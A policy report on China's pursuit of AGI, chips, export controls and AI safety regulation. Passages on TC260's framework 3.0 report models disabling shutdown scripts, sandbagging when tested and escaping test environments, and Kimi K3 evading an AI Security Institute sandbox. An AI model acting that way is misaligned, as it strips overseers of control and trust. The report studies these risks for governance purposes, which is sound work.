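Alibaba has set the most ambitious goal. In September 2025, at its Apsara cloud conference in Hangzhou, chief executive Wu Yongming called AGI "a certainty" and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) takes his speech, together with the launch of DeepSeek's R1, as a sign that the party-state now thinks general intelligence is attainable and necessary. The speech is weak evidence of the party-state's view, because Wu is a private executive whose company sells cloud computing and gains when customers expect to need more of it.

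Other company leaders spoke at AGI-Next, a summit that Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and Tsinghua University held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Zhipu's founder Tang Jie said AGI would need years of sustained investment. He wanted new kinds of model that could remember and keep learning, as well as larger versions of existing ones.

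Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, quoted a conversation with his company's chatbot, Kimi, to argue that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. Tencent's Yao Shunyu talked more about obstacles, including China's lack of advanced chipmaking machines and of people willing to take very risky research bets.

Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, acknowledged in 2025 that the company was betting on three routes to AGI: mathematics and code, natural language, and multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text). It also reports that ByteDance calls world models one pathway to AGI.

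These companies may mean something fairly modest by AGI. In conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin found that Chinese developers defined AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they are convinced that human-level AI is coming but have not embraced the idea of artificial superintelligence. Wu's speech is an obvious exception.

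### Models that train their successors

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement, became a common topic among Chinese developers in late 2026. Tang called it a critical path to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, 2 November 2026). By 21 November, Tencent's chief AI scientist had called it "a very plain idea" (reported by jacquesthibs).

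Zhipu planned to spend about 60% of a $5 billion fundraising, or about $3 billion, on its GLM models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). That amount also covers ordinary model development, not only self-training.

"Fully self-training" could describe quite different systems. A weakly self-training model would write its own practice problems, check its answers and learn from the results, while engineers still designed the next model. A strongly self-training model would design its successor, run the experiments and decide when the successor was good enough, which would remove people from most of the process.

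In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed a scale for self-improving AI in a paper called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. At level 1, people lead most of the development. At higher levels, systems find their own weaknesses and decide how to fix them, and eventually improve the way they improve themselves. The paper is a roadmap and had not been peer reviewed.

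Experiments so far have been much more limited. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a system called A-Evolve-Training, which tested different ways of training a 30-billion-parameter language model and used the results to plan its next experiments. After four rounds, the model's test scores had improved modestly. Peter Bentley of University College London said it was "nonsense" that AI would soon produce better and better AI by itself. He said a system would also need to improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. The Chinese researchers acknowledge that the process could need enormous amounts of compute and continued human supervision.

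Qian argues that MiniMax and the Shanghai Innovation Institute are in effect attempting recursive self-improvement, though neither uses the term. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. The institute, a state-backed laboratory, claimed in September 2025 that its system had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian argues that Western analysts miss such work when they search Chinese texts for their own terms.

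Her warning about vocabulary is sound, but these figures don't show how far self-improvement has gone. AI can write most of a company's code while people still choose the experiments and interpret the results. The number of designs is also little evidence unless we know how many beat existing ones. As Qian recognises, companies would build coding agents anyway because customers pay for them.

### State laboratories and the embodied route

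Several state-backed laboratories doubt that larger language models will be enough for AGI. They favour embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world or a close simulation of it. A robot would use a world model to predict the result of an action, take the action, and correct the model where the prediction was wrong. Supporters hope that after enough cycles the robot would understand things it could never learn from text.

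The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence predicted that world models would become the main pathway to AGI in 2026. Its director, Wang Zhongyuan, thinks contact with people in the physical world is essential. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, wants machines to develop their own values by learning from human examples. The Shanghai AI Laboratory also trains language models, but its director, Zhou Bowen, places embodied interaction in the final stage of progress toward AGI.

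Wuhan, in central China, is a test site for these ideas. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects there. In the first, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone have supplied AI to the city's industry since 2021. Their main model, Zidong Taichu, reportedly has 100 billion parameters. In the second, a Peking University institute with Zhu as chief scientist is building a "large-scale social simulator" of how individuals and groups behave in a virtual city. Zhu said in October 2024 that officials could use it to monitor population flows and get early warnings. The developers expect the AI to become more general as it learns from the activity it helps to manage.

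The Wuhan AI Computing Center, which hosts Zidong Taichu, had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. One petaflop is 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly what one Nvidia H100 chip delivers in AI training. At full capacity, the centre would need about eight years to perform 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in China's proposed export controls on large models. The city expected to have 30,000 petaflops in 2025, which could do the same work in 39 days, but that capacity is spread over several centres that serve hundreds of companies.

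The centre is therefore far too small for a crash programme to scale up language models. But its backers are betting that good real-world data will reduce the need for compute, so its size doesn't show how seriously they take AGI. Their claims also warrant some caution, because much of what outsiders know about the projects comes from the institutes' own websites and speeches, and promising AGI may help a laboratory get funding.

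Qian thinks the embodied theory appeals to Chinese researchers partly because, if AGI depends on robots and physical data, China's factories are an advantage and its shortage of chips matters less. American companies, which have plenty of chips and less manufacturing, favour a theory in which software matters most.

### Money and chips

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese companies do. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony given to a committee of Congress in April 2026, cites a Reuters report that the investment firm Bridgewater estimated big technology companies' AI investment at about $650 billion for 2026. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba would exceed its plan to spend $50 billion. That plan covered three years, or about $17 billion a year. Even if Alibaba doubled that, it would spend about 5% of the American total. Alibaba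 is only one company, but the gap is too large for the other Chinese developers to close.

Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at AGI-Next that the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. He said that serving customers used most of his team's compute, whereas he thought American laboratories put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research.

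Suppose an American company has 100 units of compute and uses half for research, while a Chinese company has 10 units and uses 80% to serve customers. The American company then has 50 units for research and the Chinese company has at most two, so a tenfold gap in total compute becomes at least a 25-fold gap in research compute.

Chinese developers also struggle to earn enough to buy more chips. Apart from video generation, AI services bring in little revenue in China, so the companies increasingly depend on customers abroad. Some state support comes through ownership. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and investors value it partly because they expect the state to underwrite its success, according to Graylin and colleagues. Central and local governments want shares in other start-ups, but companies that plan to do business abroad often resist because state ownership can put off foreign customers.

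Chinese engineers told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips are roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting many chips. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, whose full version is due in the fourth quarter of 2026, links up to 8,192 chips that work like a single large computer. Connecting more chips helps with training but does less to cut the cost of each answer a model gives. Engineers also lose time adapting their software to Chinese hardware. Zhipu has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips.

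Chinese companies still rely largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips for their most advanced models, and use them through partners abroad. Moonshot has allegedly used them in South-East Asia. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, an older but still powerful chip. But the American limits on overseas data centres in November 2026 targeted Chinese companies' use of chips abroad.

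Supporters of export controls say that weaker chips and wasted engineering time are the intended effects. They also point to projections in Congress that China will not make a chip equal to the H200 until 2028. Critics reply that the controls have pushed Chinese companies to build alternatives they will keep even if Washington lifts the restrictions. Graylin accepts parts of both arguments. He thinks the controls do hinder Chinese companies' work at the frontier but that tightening them further will achieve less. He wrote this in July, before the offshore limits, which may be harder to get around.

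The value of a delay also depends on how soon superintelligence might arrive. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that without a clear path to superintelligence, strict controls mainly cost American companies sales. But if self-improving AI were a year or two away, even a six-month delay could matter a great deal. The article's claim that progress had plateaued looks weak after the models released in 2026.

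### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers often express the capability gap as a lag, the time between the release of an American model and that of a Chinese model with similar results. The length of the lag depends on the test. A Chinese model might match an American one at office work within a few months but take much longer to match it at breaking into computer networks. The lag on cyber tasks is more useful for judging security risks, and the lag on a broad index for judging general progress. Neither covers models that companies have not released.

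Chinese developers' estimates of their gap with the United States changed quickly during 2026. In January, Tang said the gap might still be widening. He thought Chinese companies' success with open-weight models made it look smaller because the best American models were closed. In June, he told Elon Musk that China would have a model that matched Anthropic's Mythos by the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, first appeared in April, so a match in December would mean a lag of about eight months.

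Moonshot's Kimi K3 made this more plausible. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria said in *Kimi and Xi* that Americans had seemed to be pulling further ahead until GLM-5.2 and then, in July, Kimi K3 ended that "illusion". But GLM-5.5 is delayed, so Tang's own company may miss his deadline.

A short lag also doesn't mean the two sides are equally strong. If a Chinese company matches an American model eight months later but can run only a tenth as many copies, it will have fewer agents writing code, running experiments or searching for security flaws. Having fewer agents could matter more than the lag if AI systems come to do most AI research.

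### Is China racing to AGI?

Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown's CSET call AGI the goal of DeepSeek and of "other Chinese companies, institutes, and the national government". They warn that China may reach it through better algorithms or a different kind of system.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue the opposite in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025). They say that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, that its leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and that there are no signs of a major investment like the Manhattan Project. They argue that American companies are racing each other and using the fear of Chinese AGI to oppose regulation. Chan likewise told Congress that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

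The two sides agree that Beijing is spreading AI through the economy and that Chinese models have come closer to the frontier. Neither has identified a single state programme that concentrates money and chips on AGI. They disagree on three points.

The sources differ partly in who they count as "China". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke look mostly at the government, an approach that can overlook a race run by companies. Hannas and colleagues treat companies, institutes and the state as parts of one effort, which risks mistaking a founder's ambition for national policy. Later events have made the Wire China article of 14 September 2025 less convincing about companies. Wu gave his speech on superintelligence ten days after it came out, and Zhipu's plans for self-training models followed in 2026. A newer article in The Wire China calls it a misconception that Chinese laboratories aren't focused on the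 frontier.

Hannas, Chang and colleagues also used different definitions in their 2022 and 2025 studies. In *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), they rejected the usual link between AGI and human-level intelligence. They preferred to study "general AI", meaning broadly capable systems that can work on their own in new situations, and thought it unproductive to ask who would reach AGI first. By that definition, a very large share of AI research counts as progress towards general AI. Their 2025 study returns to the usual human-level definition, so its claim about a race needs more evidence than the earlier claim about research.

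The deepest disagreement is over the purpose of spreading AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see it as an economic policy that competes with AGI for attention. Hannas and colleagues see it as part of the route to AGI, since a system that runs factories and city services also learns from them. If Hannas and colleagues are right, some of the money for AI in factories also funds AGI development, and Beijing could be racing to build AGI without a separate programme for it.

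Qian takes a middle position, calling Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". She describes a movement that began among scientists and companies and is slowly gaining influence among top leaders. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo at its study session on AI in April 2025, thinks AGI requires a machine to deal with its physical surroundings and with people, as well as process data. The Five-Year Plan's list of promising technologies also closely matches the route to AGI that scientists had been describing. Qian's account fits the evidence best. Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI as fast as their chips allow, while the state supports them, benefits from their work and spends most of its own effort elsewhere.

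Records of how the state allocates compute could settle much of the dispute. Suppose Beijing controlled 100,000 advanced chips. If it gave 80,000 of them to one or two laboratories for ever-larger training runs, with no customers or adoption targets, it would be racing in the ordinary sense. If it spread the chips among telecom operators, hospitals and factories, it would be putting adoption first. Identifying the embodied route would also require checking whether data from those places returned to a central model that the state kept paying for even when it produced nothing useful.

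The government is already making a small version of this choice by working with Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to allocate advanced production capacity. Triolo expects the first users of Huawei's SuperPoD to be Huawei itself, state-backed clouds, telecom operators, state-owned companies and laboratories that need fully Chinese equipment, rather than the independent companies closest to the frontier. That would fit a policy of adoption and self-reliance better than a race to AGI. But companies such as Moonshot prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them, so the allocation would partly reflect those companies' own preferences.

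### Why scarce chips are not restraint

A company that can't get enough chips may release new models no faster than one that has plenty and chooses to go slowly. But if both received another 50,000 chips, the first would start a larger training run at once, while the second would keep to its planned pace and perhaps use the chips for safety tests or to serve existing customers.

By that test, Chinese companies are not holding back. They have looked abroad for Blackwell chips and done the extra work of adapting models to Huawei's hardware. Alibaba and Tencent have also lobbied Washington to remove them from its restricted lists. Companies that wanted to slow down would have little reason to do any of this for their most advanced models. The slow release of a Chinese model is therefore almost no evidence that its developer, or Beijing, would accept a pause.

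Chip shortages can also make development less safe. Several people in the industry told Graylin that companies facing them are more likely to skimp on testing.

The next few years should provide better evidence, because Chinese companies may get more chips from Huawei or, if Washington allows it, from Nvidia. Outsiders could then watch whether the largest training runs grow with the supply. But training could slow for reasons other than restraint. Beijing might turn down American chips to protect Huawei's sales, or a company might move chips from training to serving customers because that pays better. A slowdown would look like restraint if officials or the company tied it to a particular danger, applied it to state laboratories and offshore data centres as well, and kept to it after chips became plentiful.

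## What safety rules and company practice have held back so far

Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot off the market. In August 2026, Zhipu delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) because of the risk of cyberattacks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, calls this a staged release. Both restraints apply after a model has been trained. The AI rules now in force do not limit how capable a model a company may train, although the party-state could still order a company to stop.

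### Binding rules and the filing process

The CAC and other agencies have issued three main sets of binding rules on AI services. The algorithm rules, in force since March 2022, cover software that ranks and recommends content. The deepfake rules followed in January 2023 and require companies to label synthetic media that could mislead people. The generative AI rules of August 2023 cover chatbots and similar services for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public there.

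A company that wants to launch a chatbot goes through roughly these steps:

1. It checks whether the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots.
2. It tests the model and its training data against a national standard, mostly for forbidden content. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must pass.
3. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions, blocked keywords and rules for labelling data.
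4. The provincial office reviews the file, tests the model and may demand changes before it passes the case to the CAC in Beijing.
5. If the CAC approves, the company receives a filing number and can launch.

A company that fails can't offer the chatbot to the Chinese public, but it can keep training the model. Regulators can also order changes to a service or suspend it after launch. The rules don't clearly apply to a company that only posts its model's weights online for others to download.

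Rules about data can slow training indirectly. The CAC's first draft rules in 2023 would have required all training data to comply with China's information controls. Early Chinese models had learned from sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia, which contain material that China censors. According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, the draft would have delayed the training of new models by months. The CAC softened it after scholars and companies objected.

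The binding rules are weaker on dangerous capabilities. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has advised on Chinese AI regulation, said that developers of frontier models don't have to do regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She said the system relies mostly on researchers to behave ethically and to tell the government promptly about problems (interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*).

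### Newer laws, guidelines and drafts

The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026 and includes a provision on AI. AI Safety in China describes the provision as mainly a policy signal that places no new binding duties on AI developers.

In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a security risk in a policy on AI agents. According to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, developers have to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. "Loss of control" here probably refers more to an agent that deletes the wrong files or ignores a stop command than to a superintelligence that escapes for good. In the view of Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, officials worry less about AI becoming "too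 smart" than about the effects of autonomous agents on society.

Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, says it would be the world's first. Once final, the standard could keep unsafe agents off the market.

TC260's emergency-response guidelines, published in September 2025, explain how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents, but they give nobody a new power to stop a model. Two months later, a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, went further and published a report recommending international emergency protocols that include suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. Around 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed to the report. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, so the idea seems to have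 come from the experts rather than political leaders.

Most of TC260's standards are voluntary, but the CAC can enforce a standard by using it to judge filings, as it does for chatbots. TC260 set up a working group for AI safety in March 2026, chaired by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In May the group discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* describes a draft that would sort AI applications into five levels by the likelihood and severity of harm. These levels can be applied to a medical chatbot or a factory agent, but not to a model still in training, which has no application to grade.

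Export controls could stop Chinese companies from transferring models abroad, but not from training them. By June 2026, the commerce ministry was leading closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to China's best models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reported in July that the options ranged from registering basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

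The draft controls of October 2026 would cover the core technology of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, among other thresholds. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, so the controls would cover a model that size. But Concordia AI says they are "not the end of open weight".

Safety may not be the main reason for these controls. A contributor to a DigiChina forum in the summer of 2026 couldn't tell whether the talk of restrictions came from concern that AI would escape human intentions or from fear that technology would leak. A rule meant to keep Chinese know-how at home would leave a dangerous model available to Chinese users.

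The AI law could restrict development the most, if it ever passes. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences leads one of two groups of scholars drafting model laws. In late 2025 he proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. According to AI Safety in China, he cited warnings that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival, but acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether China needs a comprehensive law.

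Both groups have since given more attention to extreme risks. AI Safety in China reported in spring 2026 that Zhou's institute wants developers to monitor and prevent catastrophic crises caused by loss of control. The life-cycle legislation that the NDRC announced in November could draw on this work, though it is unclear whether officials want the power to suspend training.

| Instrument | Legal force | What officials could stop with it |
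| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm, deepfake and generative AI rules | Binding | Release to the mainland public, and later use |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Binding | Nothing new in AI development |
| Agent policy of May 2026 | Government policy, with a mandatory standard in preparation | Some uses now, and probably releases once the standard is final |
| Emergency-response guidelines | Voluntary | Nothing directly |
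| TC260's framework and most of its standards | Voluntary, unless a regulator applies them | Releases, where the CAC uses a standard in filing |
| Draft export controls | Binding once final | Transfers abroad |
| AI law | In preparation | Possibly training, release and use |

Beijing has no legal power to halt training, but Xi could still do it by having an official telephone the company. A law would settle in advance who decides, what evidence they need and when training may resume. Without one, officials would have to work this out during an emergency.

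### Loss of control in three versions of the framework

Since 2024, TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* presents the updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without writing new binding law. TC260 treated loss of control as a remote possibility in the first version and illustrates it with recent cases in the third.

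TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) treated loss of control as an extreme scenario in which AI becomes self-aware and escapes human control. The framework set out broad principles and general countermeasures.

In version 2.0 of the framework, published in September 2025, TC260 made preventing loss of control a governing principle and listed more than 30 safety measures for different stages of a system's life. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and some systems should have kill switches. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new approach a "major leap", China Daily reported. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that version 2.0 discussed catastrophic risks in more depth than version 1.0, and thought the framework might foreshadow technical standards and possibly regulations.

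Part of that discussion uses "loss of control" to mean the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so a count of the phrase would overstate TC260's concern about AI escaping human control.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* came out on 14 September 2026. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human control. It also describes models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems. It cites industry reports for these cases but doesn't name the models.

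TC260 also covers agents and robots separately for the first time. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, explained in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that an agent's online actions can now affect the physical world.

Version 3.0 asks developers and operators to:

- build safety into a product's design, development, launch, operation and retirement
- combine their own assessments with outside checks, and accept spot checks by regulators
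- match their safeguards to the level of risk, which has five grades
- give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs
- require human approval for an agent's high-risk actions
- withdraw an agent's credentials and shut down leftover processes when they retire it.

The first two points come from the state broadcaster 央广网's report *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). The grades and the rules for agents come from OhmyNews' Korean analysis of the framework, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*.

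The framework is not mandatory, but Wen expects regulators to use it as a standard, which gives companies a reason to follow it. Enforcement would need better testing. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC data centre, told the broadcaster that China still lacks routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards.

TC260's framework is better suited to limiting particular uses of AI than to pausing its development. It calls AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). It grades risk by how people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. Only the last criterion could apply during training. The framework also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off chips and software.

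### Why CAICT ranked loss of control lower

In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control of AGI scored very high on severity but low on likelihood and maturity, so CAICT gave it medium-to-low priority. Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, at medium.

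This ranking depends heavily on how likelihood is weighted. In an invented example, a leak has a 50% chance of causing one unit of harm in a year, and loss of control has a 0.1% chance of causing 10,000 units. The expected harm is half a unit for the leak and ten units for loss of control. CAICT could reply that nobody can estimate the second probability reliably, and that officials can do more about harms that already exist. It did call for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

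In February 2026 CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new categories.

CAICT and TC260 differ less than they appear to. A CAICT expert is a vice-chair of TC260's working group on AI safety, and TC260 wrote version 3.0 ten months later, after several reports of models breaking out of test environments. Those incidents may explain the change in tone better than a dispute between ministries does.

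### Promises and release decisions by companies

Thirteen Chinese companies signed commitments on agent safety in February 2026, adding to the safety pledge that 17 had signed in December 2024. The AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT, organised the new commitments. Signing required little of the companies, because a company can promise to test its agents without giving up any planned model.

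In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that sorts models into three zones by risk. Models in the green zone can go into routine use, and those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, its deployment, development or both must stop. The laboratory's tests that year placed recent models in the green and yellow zones, so the framework didn't require anyone to stop. The laboratory is state-backed, but it can't impose its thresholds on Alibaba or Moonshot.

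Zhipu's handling of GLM-5.3 is better evidence because the company held back something it had ready. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported Zhipu's claim that the model beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark. The vulnerabilities it found included some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache projects, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

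Delaying a model's release gives defenders time to use it before attackers can download it. Zhipu invited open-source maintainers to have a GLM model scan their code for flaws. If they needed six weeks to repair a flaw, a two-week delay would be too short to protect their users.

By delaying, Zhipu risked letting rivals publish first and win over developers. But the delay was also good publicity, because Zhipu could advertise a model too strong for immediate release while still planning to release it. Zhipu also presented the model as valuable to defenders. The episode shows that a Chinese company will postpone a release over a specific danger, but it is much weaker evidence that Zhipu would stop training a stronger model, which would hurt the company more.

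In the autumn, Moonshot restricted the use of Kimi for cyberattacks and ByteDance set up a new safety department, Concordia AI reported in October. Moonshot's curbs cover one use of its model. ByteDance's department could restrict more, depending on whether its head can veto a release and how much computing time it gets for tests.

Companies and officials may also slow releases for reasons other than safety. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees the AI race as a decade-long contest over whose technology the developing world relies on and whose industries make the best use of AI. She thinks this helps explain China's tighter regulation and its willingness to slow model releases. On her account, Beijing can accept a delay of a few months but would have no reason to give up the next generation of models.

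### What independent tests have found

CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models in July 2025, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. Testers asked the models to write code from a description and to rewrite or explain existing code, then checked the responses for mistakes and for help with attacks. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". It didn't identify which model got which rating in most of its published results, so customers couldn't use those results to avoid a risky model.

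The safeguards were weak. Testers without expert knowledge got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to trick them, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose.

These tests don't give CAICT a veto. In 2026 it invited companies to register their models for testing and offered certificates to participants, so a company with a dangerous model could choose not to register. CAICT's early 2026 results covered agents that run on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many didn't reliably refuse unsafe tasks.

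Stronger safeguards matter more as models get better at cyberattacks. PACEbench, a test by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other Chinese institutions, put seven frontier models in simulated networks with several computers and real defences. The models could exploit some simple flaws, but none got past defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded in late 2025 that models were not yet a significant threat in real cyberattacks. That conclusion is out of date if Zhipu's claims about GLM-5.3 are right.

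Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform regularly scores models on their dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and combines the scores into risk indices for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

In August 2026, after launching a second version of the platform, Concordia AI reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. An index like this can rise even when safeguards are no worse, if they don't improve enough to offset gains in capability. In a simplified index that multiplies capability by the rate of failed refusals, a capability score of 20 and a 50% failure rate would give a risk of 10. If the capability score tripled to 60 and the failure rate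 stayed the same, the risk would rise to 30. These laboratory scores don't measure how often people actually use a model to do harm.

In August 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

China mostly relies on state-backed standards, security assessments and outside tests like these to check developers. It has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea Anthropic supports. Monitors could see a model during training, when a warning would be most useful for a decision to pause, whereas outside testers usually see it only when the company offers it.

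### Open weights and releases that nobody can undo

Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of at least some of their strong models. This brings them users and free improvements from outsiders. The state also benefits because open models bring Chinese technical standards to developing countries and help widen the market for Chinese chips, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Xi encouraged open-source AI in July 2026, a day after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

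Open weights can also help with safety. Researchers can examine a model without asking its developer for access, and security teams can adapt it for their own work. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents after more restricted American models had proved less useful. TC260 points out in version 3.0 that the safety mechanisms of closed models are hard for outsiders to audit.

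But a developer can't take open weights back. If a company finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model, it can change the model on its own servers, block an abusive customer or switch the service off. Once it publishes the weights, people can copy them to computers it doesn't control. They can then train the model a little further, at a small fraction of the original cost, until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The company can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and the old copies keep working. When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified the model once it published the weights.

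Publication is therefore a bigger decision than a launch, because a company that publishes too early can't correct the mistake. If it delays too long, it loses some customers but can still publish later. This is a reason to wait when the danger is serious and a few more months of testing could reveal it.

The strongest reply is that one company's restraint may achieve little. If an equally capable model is already available for download, publishing another adds little danger. A delay works best when the model is well ahead of every other open model, or when all the companies near the frontier delay together. GLM-5.3 may have been that far ahead in cyberattack capability, at least briefly.

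Two Chinese experts, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University, think open models don't urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in capabilities could quickly change this. They propose a permanent centre to assess the models, and three tiers based on capability and how far a model could spread. Tighter limits would apply to powerful models that could do serious harm if misused.

The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce tiers of this kind, and The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) argues that some limits may now be necessary. Tiers would let Beijing keep most of the benefits of openness, but they would work only if someone tested each model before publication and had the authority to block its release.

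Open weights also reduce the value of a later pause. If China and the United States stopped training more capable models tomorrow, people could still modify the models that companies had already published, and the pause wouldn't restore safeguards that users had removed.

### Has any Chinese developer halted training for safety?

The rules, announcements and test reports discussed here document no Chinese training run that a developer or official halted for safety. Halted runs may have gone unreported, because none of these sources is based on a search for them and companies have no general duty to disclose them. The closest case is GLM-5.3, but Zhipu had already trained it.

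A proper search would compare companies' announced plans with the models they finished, and check Chinese-language news, company filings and accounts by former staff for unexplained gaps. It would still miss private decisions. A developer might stop a training run after an alarming test and blame a technical fault, or stop because it had run out of chips and cite safety. Records from the time of the decision would be more convincing than an explanation given months later.

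## What Chinese scientists and the public say about slowing AI

People in China have been asked directly in two surveys whether they would support a pause in AI development, and about a third of respondents in each said yes. Large majorities wanted regulation. Some of the country's leading AI scientists have signed calls to pause AI or prohibit superintelligence. They advise the leadership but can't order either measure.

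### Two surveys about a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Within days, a Beijing research centre asked people in China about the idea in an anonymous online questionnaire, which 566 people had answered by 4 April. The centre's founder, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had signed the letter.

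The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports that 27% of respondents supported the six-month pause and another 6% wanted to pause all research on large models. About 31% were opposed, and 30% thought a pause wouldn't work. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about four points, so support, opposition and doubt that a pause would work were roughly equal.

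Of the 70 respondents who worked on large models, 32 (46%) opposed the pause, but 57 (81%) wanted a mandatory "ethics, safety, and governance framework" for every large model used in social services. Across the whole sample, 91% supported the framework. It would apply to models in use, so a respondent could favour it and still want no limits on what developers train.

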